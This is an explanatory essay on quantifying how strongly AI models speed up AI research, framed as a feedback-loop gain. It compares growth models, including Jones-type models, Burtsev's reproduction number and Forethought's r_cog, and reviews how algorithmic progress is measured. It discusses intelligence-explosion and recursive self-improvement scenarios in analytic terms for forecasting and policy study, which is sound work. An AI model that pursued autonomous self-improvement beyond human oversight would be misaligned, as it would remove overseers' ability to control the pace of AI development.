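# Estimating the loop gain of AI-accelerated AI research from observable quantities

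## AI progress as a feedback loop

AI companies use their current models to build the next ones. The models write training code, run experiments and grade the results, and each generation takes over some of the work researchers used to do by hand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee at a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

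Better AI models speed up AI research, which delivers the next model sooner. The open question is whether this speedup sustains itself, so that progress gets faster even if nobody adds people or chips, or fades because each further improvement takes more work than the last. Toner and colleagues put this question to a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts in July 2025 and found no consensus. They also doubt that new data will settle it, since each camp can explain away the other's evidence.

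The loop gain is the proportional boost to research from an improvement in AI capabilities, divided by the proportional loss from rising difficulty. If anyone could measure it well, we would know much more about how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress.

### Once around the loop

Suppose a researcher finds a training method that reaches the same capability with half the computing power. The company still uses all its chips, so it trains a more capable model than it otherwise could have. Its researchers use that model to debug code, run experiments overnight and handle some tasks from start to finish. This increases research effort, meaning the combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for their experiments. With more research effort, the company finds the next training method sooner, which completes the feedback loop.

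The last step, turning research effort into better algorithms, gets harder over time because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Economists call this the fishing-out effect. If the new model doubles research effort but the next improvement takes twice as much effort to find, that improvement will take as long to arrive as the last one did. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point to the same effect in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

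The step from capability to research effort can weaken too. If AI writes the code in minutes but people still have to choose the experiments, the time they take to choose limits the speed of research. Toner and colleagues name this scenario after Amdahl's law, the computer science rule that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the total time.

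Better algorithms feed back into AI research in two ways. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Higher efficiency works like population growth, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, while higher capability widens the range of tasks each one can do. Many mathematical models of the loop track only efficiency, which is far easier to quantify than intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the outcome of such models a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since developers could always put some of the effort into making AI smarter instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that the benchmark model implies that enough first-year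 computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of the papers on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Feedback loops like this are common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better computer chips run better chip-design tools, which help engineers design better chips. Yet semiconductors are among the industries that have needed more and more research to sustain their progress. Knowing that a loop exists therefore tells us little unless we also know how strong it is.

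### Loop gain

Engineers describe the strength of a feedback loop by its gain, which is the size of a signal after one trip round the loop relative to its size at the start. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, sound from the speaker enters the microphone, passes through the amplifier and comes out again. If the sound is weaker after each trip, the speaker is only somewhat louder than it would otherwise be, but if the sound is stronger, it builds into a howl.

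If the gain is 0.5 per cycle, an initial improvement of 1 adds 0.5 in the first cycle, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third, and the total approaches 2. For any gain G below one, the total approaches 1 / (1 − G). At a gain of 1.1, the first three cycles add 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, the tenth adds about 2.6, and the total grows without limit.

In AI research, the initial 1 could be a 1% improvement in algorithms that came from outside the loop, such as from one person's lucky idea. The improvement makes better models possible, and those models increase research effort. At a gain of 0.5, the extra effort eventually yields another 0.5% improvement after accounting for rising difficulty, then another 0.25%, and so on. The total levels off at about 2%, twice the initial improvement.

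A gain below one can still have a large effect. A gain of 0.9 eventually multiplies an initial improvement by 10, and a gain of 0.95 multiplies it by 20, so two groups could measure almost the same gain and reach estimates of its effect that differ by a factor of two. If the gain stays at one or above, the total grows without limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives the same threshold for the corresponding quantity, which he calls a recursive reproduction number. The term recalls epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person.

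The loop's growth rate over time depends on both the gain and the length of a cycle. At a gain of 1.1, the contribution of each cycle doubles after a little over seven cycles, which takes about seven years if a cycle lasts a year and about seven months if it lasts a month.

### The quantities in the loop

Economists express each link of the loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs constant. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more research, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the researchers raises output by about 41% (a factor of 2 to the power 0.5). Elasticities multiply along a chain, so researchers can measure each link separately and then combine them. If 1% better algorithms raise capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises research effort by 0.25%, then 1% better algorithms raise effort by 0.5%.

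Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute, or amount of calculation, needed to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, algorithmic progress had cut the compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of about 700. This measure excludes improvements in chips, which also became cheaper and more plentiful over those years.

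Compute enters the loop in three places, and the distinction matters because an AI company has to divide its chips among them:

- Training compute goes into the final runs that produce a finished model. Together with algorithmic efficiency, it determines how capable the model is.
- Experiment compute goes into the trial runs in which researchers test ideas, most of which never reach a product.
- Inference compute runs models that already exist. In the research loop, it pays for the AI agents that write code and analyse results, so it sets how many AI researchers a company can employ at once.

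Capability is the awkward one. A single benchmark, or standard test, measures it only within a narrow band: a weak model and a hopeless one both score 0%, and a strong model and a superb one both score 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gets round this by stitching many benchmarks of varying difficulty onto one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The principle resembles chess ratings. A statistical model gives every AI model a capability score C, and gives every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected result is

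score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. The slope fixes how quickly scores rise on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on the steeper ARC-AGI.

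The scale is defined by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, the original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. Claude Fable 5's score has a 90% interval of roughly 159 to 166, so gaps of a point or two between leading models mean little.

The zero of this scale is arbitrary, so defining "1% more capability" as a 1% higher index score is meaningless. Cunningham and colleagues instead treat every index point as the same proportional increase in capability. This lets them express the effect of capability on research as the percentage increase in research effort per index point. The unit of capability cancels out of the loop gain because capability appears in the loop once as an output and once as an input.

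A more serious worry is that the index may not track the abilities that drive the loop. It inherits the faults of its benchmarks, and developers can tune models to do well on those without improving them much elsewhere. The loop also runs only through abilities that help AI research. A model could gain several points from better general knowledge without becoming more useful to researchers, or become much better at designing experiments with little change in its score.

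### Good's argument

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, claimed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that such a loop must run away. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, the machine could "design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

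Good's premises imply that each machine can design a better one, but they don't imply an intelligence explosion, because they don't specify how large each improvement is. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 and designs a successor that scores 110. That successor faces a harder problem and designs a machine that scores 115, the next designs one that scores 117.5, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none ever reaches 120. The loop gain in this example is 0.5. Human intelligence is still left far behind, as Good concluded, but only because he defined the first ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses it.

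Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms. The explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop depends on an input that does not grow with intelligence. Neither possibility refutes Good's argument, but the argument needs another premise about how much each improvement adds compared with how much harder the next one is. Good offered no evidence on that, and none was available in 1965.

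### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several things. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Ord applies it even when humans still do almost all the work. Dropping the phrase helps separate three ideas that it tends to blur.

Full automation means that AI does all the research work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from AI being able to match human researchers at equal cost, which could happen while companies still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. Self-sustaining acceleration means that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises as efficiency rises, with human labour, compute and other outside inputs held constant. Efficiency that triples every year for ten years is growing fast but not accelerating in this sense, because its growth rate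 stays the same. It would be accelerating if it tripled in the first year, quadrupled in the second and quintupled in the third while a company's staff and chips stayed the same. An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues use, means that capability goes to infinity in finite time.

Full automation does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. If a company replaces a thousand researchers with AI systems that do the work of ten thousand, its rate of progress jumps. But if the gain is below one, each later improvement adds less to research effort than rising difficulty takes away, and the growth rate starts to fall again. Toner and colleagues call this outcome a "fizzle".

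Acceleration does not require full automation. People could still choose research directions while each new model multiplied their output by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research. Anthropic argues similarly that even if Claude never acquires good research judgment, the evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because each researcher now directs far more work than before. That evidence supports a speedup, but compounding also requires each further model to add a large enough gain, which a high level of output per researcher cannot establish.

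Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. The usual models make the rate of improvement proportional to some power of the current level A. If that power is above one, A becomes infinite at a definite date, so in these models all growth faster than exponential ends in infinity. Ord points out that this is an artefact of the formula. If the rate of improvement equals A × log A, the solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting level. The growth rate then rises forever, but A is finite at every date. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

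Ord traces the difference to the time one trip round the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. If the first trip takes twelve months and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips fit into two years. If every trip takes at least a month, at most 24 fit, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Training runs and experiments take time, so some such minimum seems very likely. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. People in the field read the vertical line as a sign that the model stops matching reality before that date, possibly after capability has grown by many orders of magnitude.

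## When gain outweighs rising difficulty

Economists use Charles Jones's 1995 growth model to weigh the boost from better algorithms against the loss from rising difficulty. The model explains how economic growth could stay roughly steady over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

### The Jones law of motion

For AI, the model relates the pace of improvement to research effort R and the current level of algorithmic efficiency A:

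dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left side is the improvement per unit of time, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most one, and it is below one if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's ideas, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β measures rising difficulty and is above zero if ideas get harder to find.

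Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, quadrupling efficiency halves its growth rate. To restore the old rate, the company has to double R^λ. If λ is also 0.5, that takes four times the research effort.

Efficiency appears on both sides of the law of motion, so there is a feedback loop even if AI does no research. Cunningham and colleagues call this the self-feedback loop. Its elasticity is 1 − β, so 1% higher efficiency changes the size of the next improvement by (1 − β)%. This loop could sustain an acceleration on its own only if β were negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms suggest that β is not negative. With constant effort, efficiency keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. At β = 0.5, it eventually grows with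 the square of time.

Nobody has shown that AI research must follow this law. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that it fits how research tends to work, because a good idea usually improves efficiency by some percentage and researchers find the easy ideas first. They also offer indirect evidence from production rather than research: over several decades, the costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. They name the law as one of the assumptions more likely to be wrong in a way that overturns their analysis.

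### The threshold

If AI does some of the research, better algorithms also raise research effort. The transmission factor, m, is the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. It equals the elasticity of effort with respect to capability times the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the path from efficiency through capability to effort the core feedback loop.

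A 1% improvement in efficiency then has two effects on the growth rate. The extra research effort raises it by λm%, and rising difficulty lowers it by β%. Growth accelerates if λm is larger than β, so the loop gain is

G = λm / β

and the threshold is G = 1. The net effect of a 1% improvement is to change the growth rate by β(G − 1)%.

Cunningham and colleagues arrive at the same threshold by adding the two loops. Self-sustaining acceleration requires (1 − β) + λm to exceed one. Subtracting the self-feedback term from both sides and dividing by β turns the condition into a product of three factors:

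returns to research effort × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first factor, λ/β, is the returns to research effort, r. This form is useful because two historical trends are enough to estimate r, without separate estimates of λ and β. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency, because otherwise efficiency growth would speed up or slow down. So r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, r is 1.

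The other two factors make up m, so G = r × m. If 1% better algorithms raise research effort by 0.5%, the gain is 0.5 when r is 1 and 1.25 when r is 2.5.

This rearrangement makes the strong assumption that rising difficulty affects human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute equally. Under that assumption, data on human research can be used to predict the results of AI research. If AI is good at tuning existing algorithms but poor at inventing new ones, it could run out of easy improvements sooner than the human record suggests.

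The elasticities may change over time, however, so the condition describes the loop only at one moment. A company could cross the threshold one year and fall back below it the next.

### What limits the transmission factor

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the long-run value of m from the tasks that make up research. In its model, a fixed stock of chips runs the AI researchers, and a fixed number of people do the tasks AI cannot. The loop can fail in two ways.

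If only efficiency improves, the same chips supply ever more AI labour, but the tasks that still need people limit total research effort. How tight that limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, research effort cannot exceed the human workforce divided by the square of the human-only share of tasks. That is 100 times the workforce when people have to do 10% of the tasks, and 400 times when they have to do 5%.

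If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover them all. Total effort cannot exceed human labour plus AI labour, however many tasks AI can do.

When algorithms improve by 1%, AI labour and the limit that human-only tasks impose each rise by some percentage, and in the long run m therefore equals the smaller of those two percentages. If AI labour rises by 2% but the limit rises by only 0.6%, m tends towards 0.6. Although the model never reaches full automation, progress can still accelerate as long as the human-only share of tasks keeps shrinking fast enough.

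### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev treats the threshold as a question of stability, asking whether a company's small lead over its expected path grows or shrinks.

He measures capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard, at constant prices. His capability variable x is the natural logarithm of the factor by which each task's cost has fallen, averaged over the tasks. If the cost of every task halves, x rises by ln 2, or about 0.69.

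Two quantities then determine what happens to a small lead. The first is frontier hardening, σ, the rate at which direct research becomes less productive as x rises. The second is the realised gain, the rate at which a higher x makes later research more productive. It equals χa, where a is the gain if none of it were lost and χ is the fraction that gets through review, testing and training into the next model. Burtsev calls χ operational closure. It can be high even with many people involved, if they check and use AI's work efficiently, and it can be low for a fully autonomous system whose results keep failing tests.

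The reproduction number is the realised gain divided by frontier hardening, χa/σ. To see that this is the loop gain, let x be the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. The rate of change of x is then the growth rate of A, and the Jones law becomes

dx/dt = δ × R^λ × e^(−βx)

The last term shrinks at rate β as x rises, so σ = β. Research effort rises at rate m, so R^λ rises at rate λm and χa = λm. The reproduction number is therefore λm/β, which equals G. As before, the units of capability cancel.

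The match is exact for this choice of x. In practice, Burtsev's measure includes the cost of running a model on research tasks, whereas algorithmic efficiency refers to the cost of training it. The two measures give the same ratio only if those costs fall at a constant rate relative to each other.

### The gain after full automation

Eth and Davidson illustrate r with a toy model in which AI already does all the research. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

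Suppose that each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third needs 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second needs three papers and takes 1.5 months, and the third takes a little over one month. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

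The dividing line is a factor of two because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. r is about 0.63 when the number of papers triples and about 1.7 when it grows by a factor of 1.5. In this toy model, AI labour is the only input to research and grows in step with efficiency, so m is 1 and r is the loop gain.

The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, adds experiment compute, which stays fixed. A 1% increase in AI labour therefore raises research effort by only α%, where α is between zero and one, so m equals α. Forethought's version of r, written r_cog, is defined as λα/β. Because r_cog already accounts for fixed experiment compute, it is the loop gain after full automation. The same gain equals r × α if r is defined more broadly, with compute counted as part of research effort.

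| | Boost through the loop | Loss from rising difficulty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones model with AI researchers | λm | β | G |
| Cunningham and colleagues | core feedback loop | one minus the self-feedback elasticity | three-factor product |
| Burtsev | χa | σ | reproduction number |
| Forethought, after full automation | λα | β | r_cog |

AI labour grows in step with "software" in these models partly because of how software is defined. Eth and Davidson count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. This definition includes gains in intelligence as well as efficiency, but it makes software harder to measure. Anyone who starts from data on training efficiency has to estimate how much a doubling of that efficiency increases AI labour.

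Today people still do much of the research, so m is lower than it would be after full automation. Suppose r is 2, AI labour grows in step with efficiency, and 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 0.2%. Then the gain today is 0.4, but it would rise to 2 with no change in r if AI labour later became the only input that mattered. An estimate of r above one therefore doesn't imply that progress is accelerating now.

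### Long-run growth when the gain is below one

AI companies keep hiring people and buying chips, and this growth in outside inputs can sustain progress even when the loop alone cannot. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds the same pattern without AI in a Jones-type model of a whole economy, where population growth sets the long-run growth of technology, while the share of resources that goes into research mainly affects the level of technology.

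Suppose outside inputs alone would make research effort grow at a steady rate n. Without the loop, efficiency would grow at r × n. With the loop, its growth rate g also adds to research effort, which now grows at n + mg. On a steady path, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort:

g = r(n + mg) = rn + Gg

Solving for g gives

g = rn / (1 − G)

The loop multiplies a single improvement by 1/(1 − G). It multiplies long-run growth by the same factor, because outside inputs supply a stream of new improvements and the loop amplifies each one.

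At G = 0.5, the loop doubles the growth rate. Suppose r = 1 and m = 0.5, and outside inputs double research effort every year. Efficiency would double once a year without the loop, but with it efficiency doubles twice a year, which is a quadrupling. These numbers are consistent because two doublings of efficiency add one doubling of research effort, outside inputs add another, and two doublings of effort yield two doublings of efficiency. The faster growth is steady, but growth would slow if the outside inputs stopped growing.

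Larger training runs count as an outside input here, because they improve the AIs doing research even if algorithms stay the same. The multiplier therefore compares progress with and without the feedback from better algorithms. A comparison with a world where AI didn't help research at all would show a larger difference.

The extra growth also takes time to appear. If outside inputs triple research effort every year, λ is 0.5, and the gain rises from zero to 0.5, the growth rate takes two years to get halfway to its new value. At a gain of one or more, growth has no steady rate to approach, and the formula no longer applies.

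### A large speedup is not a large gain

A speedup compares research with AI to research without it. The gain depends on how much research effort changes when AI improves, and it can differ greatly from the speedup.

Suppose AI multiplies one company's research effort by ten both before and after algorithmic efficiency doubles. The speedup is large, but the gain is zero because the doubling did not increase the multiplier. At a second company, whose staff and chips stay fixed, AI multiplies effort by 1.2 before the doubling and by 3 after it. Effort rises 2.5-fold, so m is about 1.3. If r is 1, the gain is also about 1.3, and progress accelerates.

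Cunningham and colleagues apply this reasoning to a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in productivity from AI. Models had improved by 16 index points since AI's measured benefit was around zero, so even a fourfold increase is a compound gain of only about 9% per point, below the 15% their rough calibration requires.

Progress can also be very fast while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson imagine that full automation cuts software's doubling time to one month and that r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to today's yearly progress from software and hardware combined.

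Forethought uses separate parameters for the two ideas. The first is the initial speedup from full automation, with a median guess of a factor of eight, and the second is r_cog. Doubling the initial speedup makes everything happen twice as fast but doesn't change whether progress then accelerates. Similarly, in Burtsev's basic model, adding staff or compute can speed up research without changing the reproduction number, because it scales the boost and the loss equally.

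A gain above one can still produce gradual acceleration. Forethought's median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which put the gain at 1.2. If these values stayed constant, each doubling of software would take about 3% less time than the one before. The doubling time would halve only after 20 doublings, when software would have improved a millionfold.

### How delay hides a gain above one

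In the model so far, better algorithms raise research effort immediately. In reality, a company must first train, test and deploy a new AI system. Burtsev adds this delay, τ, to his model and calculates how quickly a small lead grows.

Let v be the current growth rate of efficiency. Without the loop, a lead in the logarithm of efficiency shrinks at rate vβ, because a company that is ahead meets the harder problems sooner. The loop adds to the lead, but in proportion to what the lead was τ years ago. If the lead grows at rate s, these effects balance when

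s + vβ = vβG × e^(−sτ)

For any delay, s is positive if G is above one and negative if it is below. The delay affects how fast the lead changes, but not which side of the threshold the company is on. Close to the threshold, the solution is approximately

s ≈ vβ(G − 1) / (1 + vβGτ)

Suppose efficiency triples every year (so v is about 1.1), β is 0.5, and the delay is six months. At a gain of 1.1, s is about 0.04, so a 1% lead becomes a 1.04% lead after a year and takes 16 years to double. Growth this slow would be very hard to detect in real data. At a gain of 2, the lead doubles in just under two years.

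More researchers and chips raise v, which makes the lead grow faster, but only up to a point. However large v becomes, s cannot exceed

ln(G) / τ

At a gain of 1.1 and a six-month delay, the limit is about 0.19 per year, so the lead takes at least 3.6 years to double. That is a little over seven cycles, which matches the cycle-by-cycle calculation. To double its lead faster, the company needs a higher gain or a shorter delay.

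If the delay and the gain both stay constant, and the gain is above one, the logarithm of efficiency eventually grows exponentially at this limiting rate, so efficiency itself grows doubly exponentially. This agrees with Ord's result that a fixed delay allows faster-than-exponential growth but rules out reaching infinity at a finite date.

Burtsev also simulates several scenarios with a six-month delay and two capability milestones. The milestones arrive after 24 and 96 years without the loop, after about 21 and 74 years with a weak loop whose gain never reaches one, and after 4.5 and 4.95 years with his strongest loop. These values are illustrative. He set the 24 years to match surveys of expert opinion, and he chose the loop's strength and the shape of the difficulty curve to show different kinds of behaviour, since no direct measurements of them exist.

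A company can shorten the delay by giving up some capability. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could make training runs three times shorter and leave a factor of ten for a larger model. In one variant of Forethought's model, training runs have to halve in length each time the pace of software progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of software. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six. This slows acceleration but doesn't change the threshold. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though they leave open the possibility that companies cannot keep shortening training runs while holding r above one.

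## Measuring how fast algorithms improve

Estimating the returns to research effort requires the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can look up a model's release date and scores, and for some models they also know the approximate training compute. They infer algorithmic progress as a residual, the growth in capability that growth in training compute does not explain.

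The residual includes better training data as well as better algorithms, because both let a company reach the same capability with less compute. Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026, therefore prefers the term "software progress".

### How to calculate the residual

Researchers multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute, which is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same capability with older algorithms.

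Made-up numbers show how the calculation works:

1. The best models gain 12 index points in a year.
2. With unchanged algorithms, ten times the compute would add 8 points.
3. Twelve points are therefore worth one and a half tenfold increases, so effective compute grew by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32.
4. Training compute grew by a factor of 5.
5. Algorithmic efficiency accounts for the rest, a factor of about 6.

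The second step is the weakest. If ten times the compute is worth 10 points, the answer falls to about 3, and if it is worth 6 points, the answer rises to 20. Companies improved their algorithms and enlarged their training runs in the same years, so it is hard to tell what the extra compute would have achieved on its own.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes an estimate of this kind with the method behind the capability index. It puts 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks and finds that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). These are the units of an earlier version of the index, in which 0.55 is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It then uses data on training compute to work out how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. Epoch AI reports the result as a sixfold fall each year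 in the compute needed for a given capability.

A simpler method is to compare two models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. Epoch AI used earlier GPT models to gauge how MMLU scores rise with compute, and estimates that algorithms improved by a factor of two to five a year, which compounds to roughly 30 to 3,000 over five years.

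### Why the estimates differ

Four estimates show how much depends on what researchers choose to measure:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times | Pretraining | Models from 2012 to 2023 |
| About 6 times | Finished models at the frontier | Capability index, with models up to November 2025 |
| About 10 times | All training | Ho's judgment in February 2026 |
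| 16 to 60 times | Catching up with an existing capability level | Models from 2023 to 2025 |

The first estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out progress from post-training, the stage that follows. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. This stage turned ordinary language models into reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

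The capability index scores finished models, so it captures some of the gains from post-training. Ho thinks no published estimate captures them fully, because companies release too little data on how much compute post-training uses. His best guess for all training is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but he warns that this guess might change from day to day.

The highest estimates measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls after the first model reaches it. The median across capability levels is a 16-fold fall a year, and a weighted average gives nearly 60-fold. Estimates for individual levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, because some of the trend lines are based on only a few models.

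Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because developers already know the capability is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The first model to reach a level may also have used far more compute than it needed, which makes later models look more efficient. Catch-up rates indicate how quickly capabilities spread, but they probably overstate how fast a leading company's own algorithms improve.

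Another weakness of many statistical estimates is that they assume all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. If the companies with the best algorithms also train the largest models, the analysis attributes some of the benefit of good algorithms to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If companies with weak algorithms make up for them with extra compute, the analysis overestimates progress. Ho reports an objection from Parker Whitfill that, because of this problem, progress could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers estimated, and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

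Even so, several methods suggest that algorithms improve severalfold each year. The source of so much progress is harder to explain. If algorithms improved tenfold each year, they would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Beren Millidge attributes most of the progress to data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they select text carefully, pay for specialist data and use AI to write training material.

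If Millidge is right, some of the measured progress may depend on companies' spending on data rather than on research. The residual does not separate data bought from human experts, which is an outside input to the loop, from material that AI models write, which comes from inside it.

### Algorithms that help only at large scale

Another possible source is that some algorithms help more as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models using the LSTM, a design common in language models before 2017, and the transformer, which replaced it. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

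Extending these trends to 10^23 operations, roughly the largest training runs in their data, gives a total gain of more than 20,000. Most of it comes from switching from LSTMs to transformers and from better balancing the size of a model against the amount of text it trains on. The other improvements they studied add little, and their benefits do not seem to grow with scale.

This is a problem for the residual method, which usually assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose a company discovers a training method when its largest runs use 10^22 operations. The method makes no difference at that size, but its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The company then increases its compute tenfold every year for three years and discovers nothing else.

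By the end, its largest runs use 10^25 operations and the method gives an eightfold advantage. The researchers made one discovery at the start, and its advantage grew because compute grew. With compute fixed at 10^22 operations, efficiency would not have improved at all. Someone who compared the first and last models would still conclude that algorithmic efficiency had doubled every year.

By definition, only gains at constant compute count towards self-sustaining acceleration. If past gains depended on larger training runs, the historical rate overstates how much progress research effort can produce alone, so estimates of the returns to research effort will be too high.

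How far to adjust for this is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments with at most 10^18 operations, so their result at 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Their estimate of 2.23 times a year, well below Ho's 10, also leaves out most gains from data and post-training. Ho also notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms alone cannot easily explain. He thinks better data and scale dependence both matter.

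### Measuring progress over shorter periods

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of algorithmic progress but argues that the effect is probably small. The size of the effect depends on how much a company's training compute grows between measurements.

In his made-up example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3. But the new algorithms were used with three times as much compute. To remove that advantage, the company should train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the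 gain at constant compute is 2.5.

The correction shrinks if the company measures more often. In the earlier example of the method that improves with scale, a single comparison after three years gives a gain of 8. With yearly comparisons, the first gives a gain of 2 and the later ones give no further gain, because by then the old and new algorithms both include the method. With comparisons every three months, the total gain is about 1.2, close to the true figure of 1.

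Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, in which case their internal estimates need little correction. The public estimates still need it, because they compare models released years apart. Davidson wants companies to publish how their new algorithms perform with the previous year's compute. That would give outsiders a rate at constant compute, which the public estimates in the table do not provide.

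### The pretraining loss curves

Companies also track progress with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training, but they seldom publish it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures back to GPT-3.5. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes that companies use loss as a shared measure of progress and as a basis for safety standards.

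In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's loss is calculated. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss for that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "chocolate". The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens, and lower is better.

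OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and 0.76 corresponds to about 47%.

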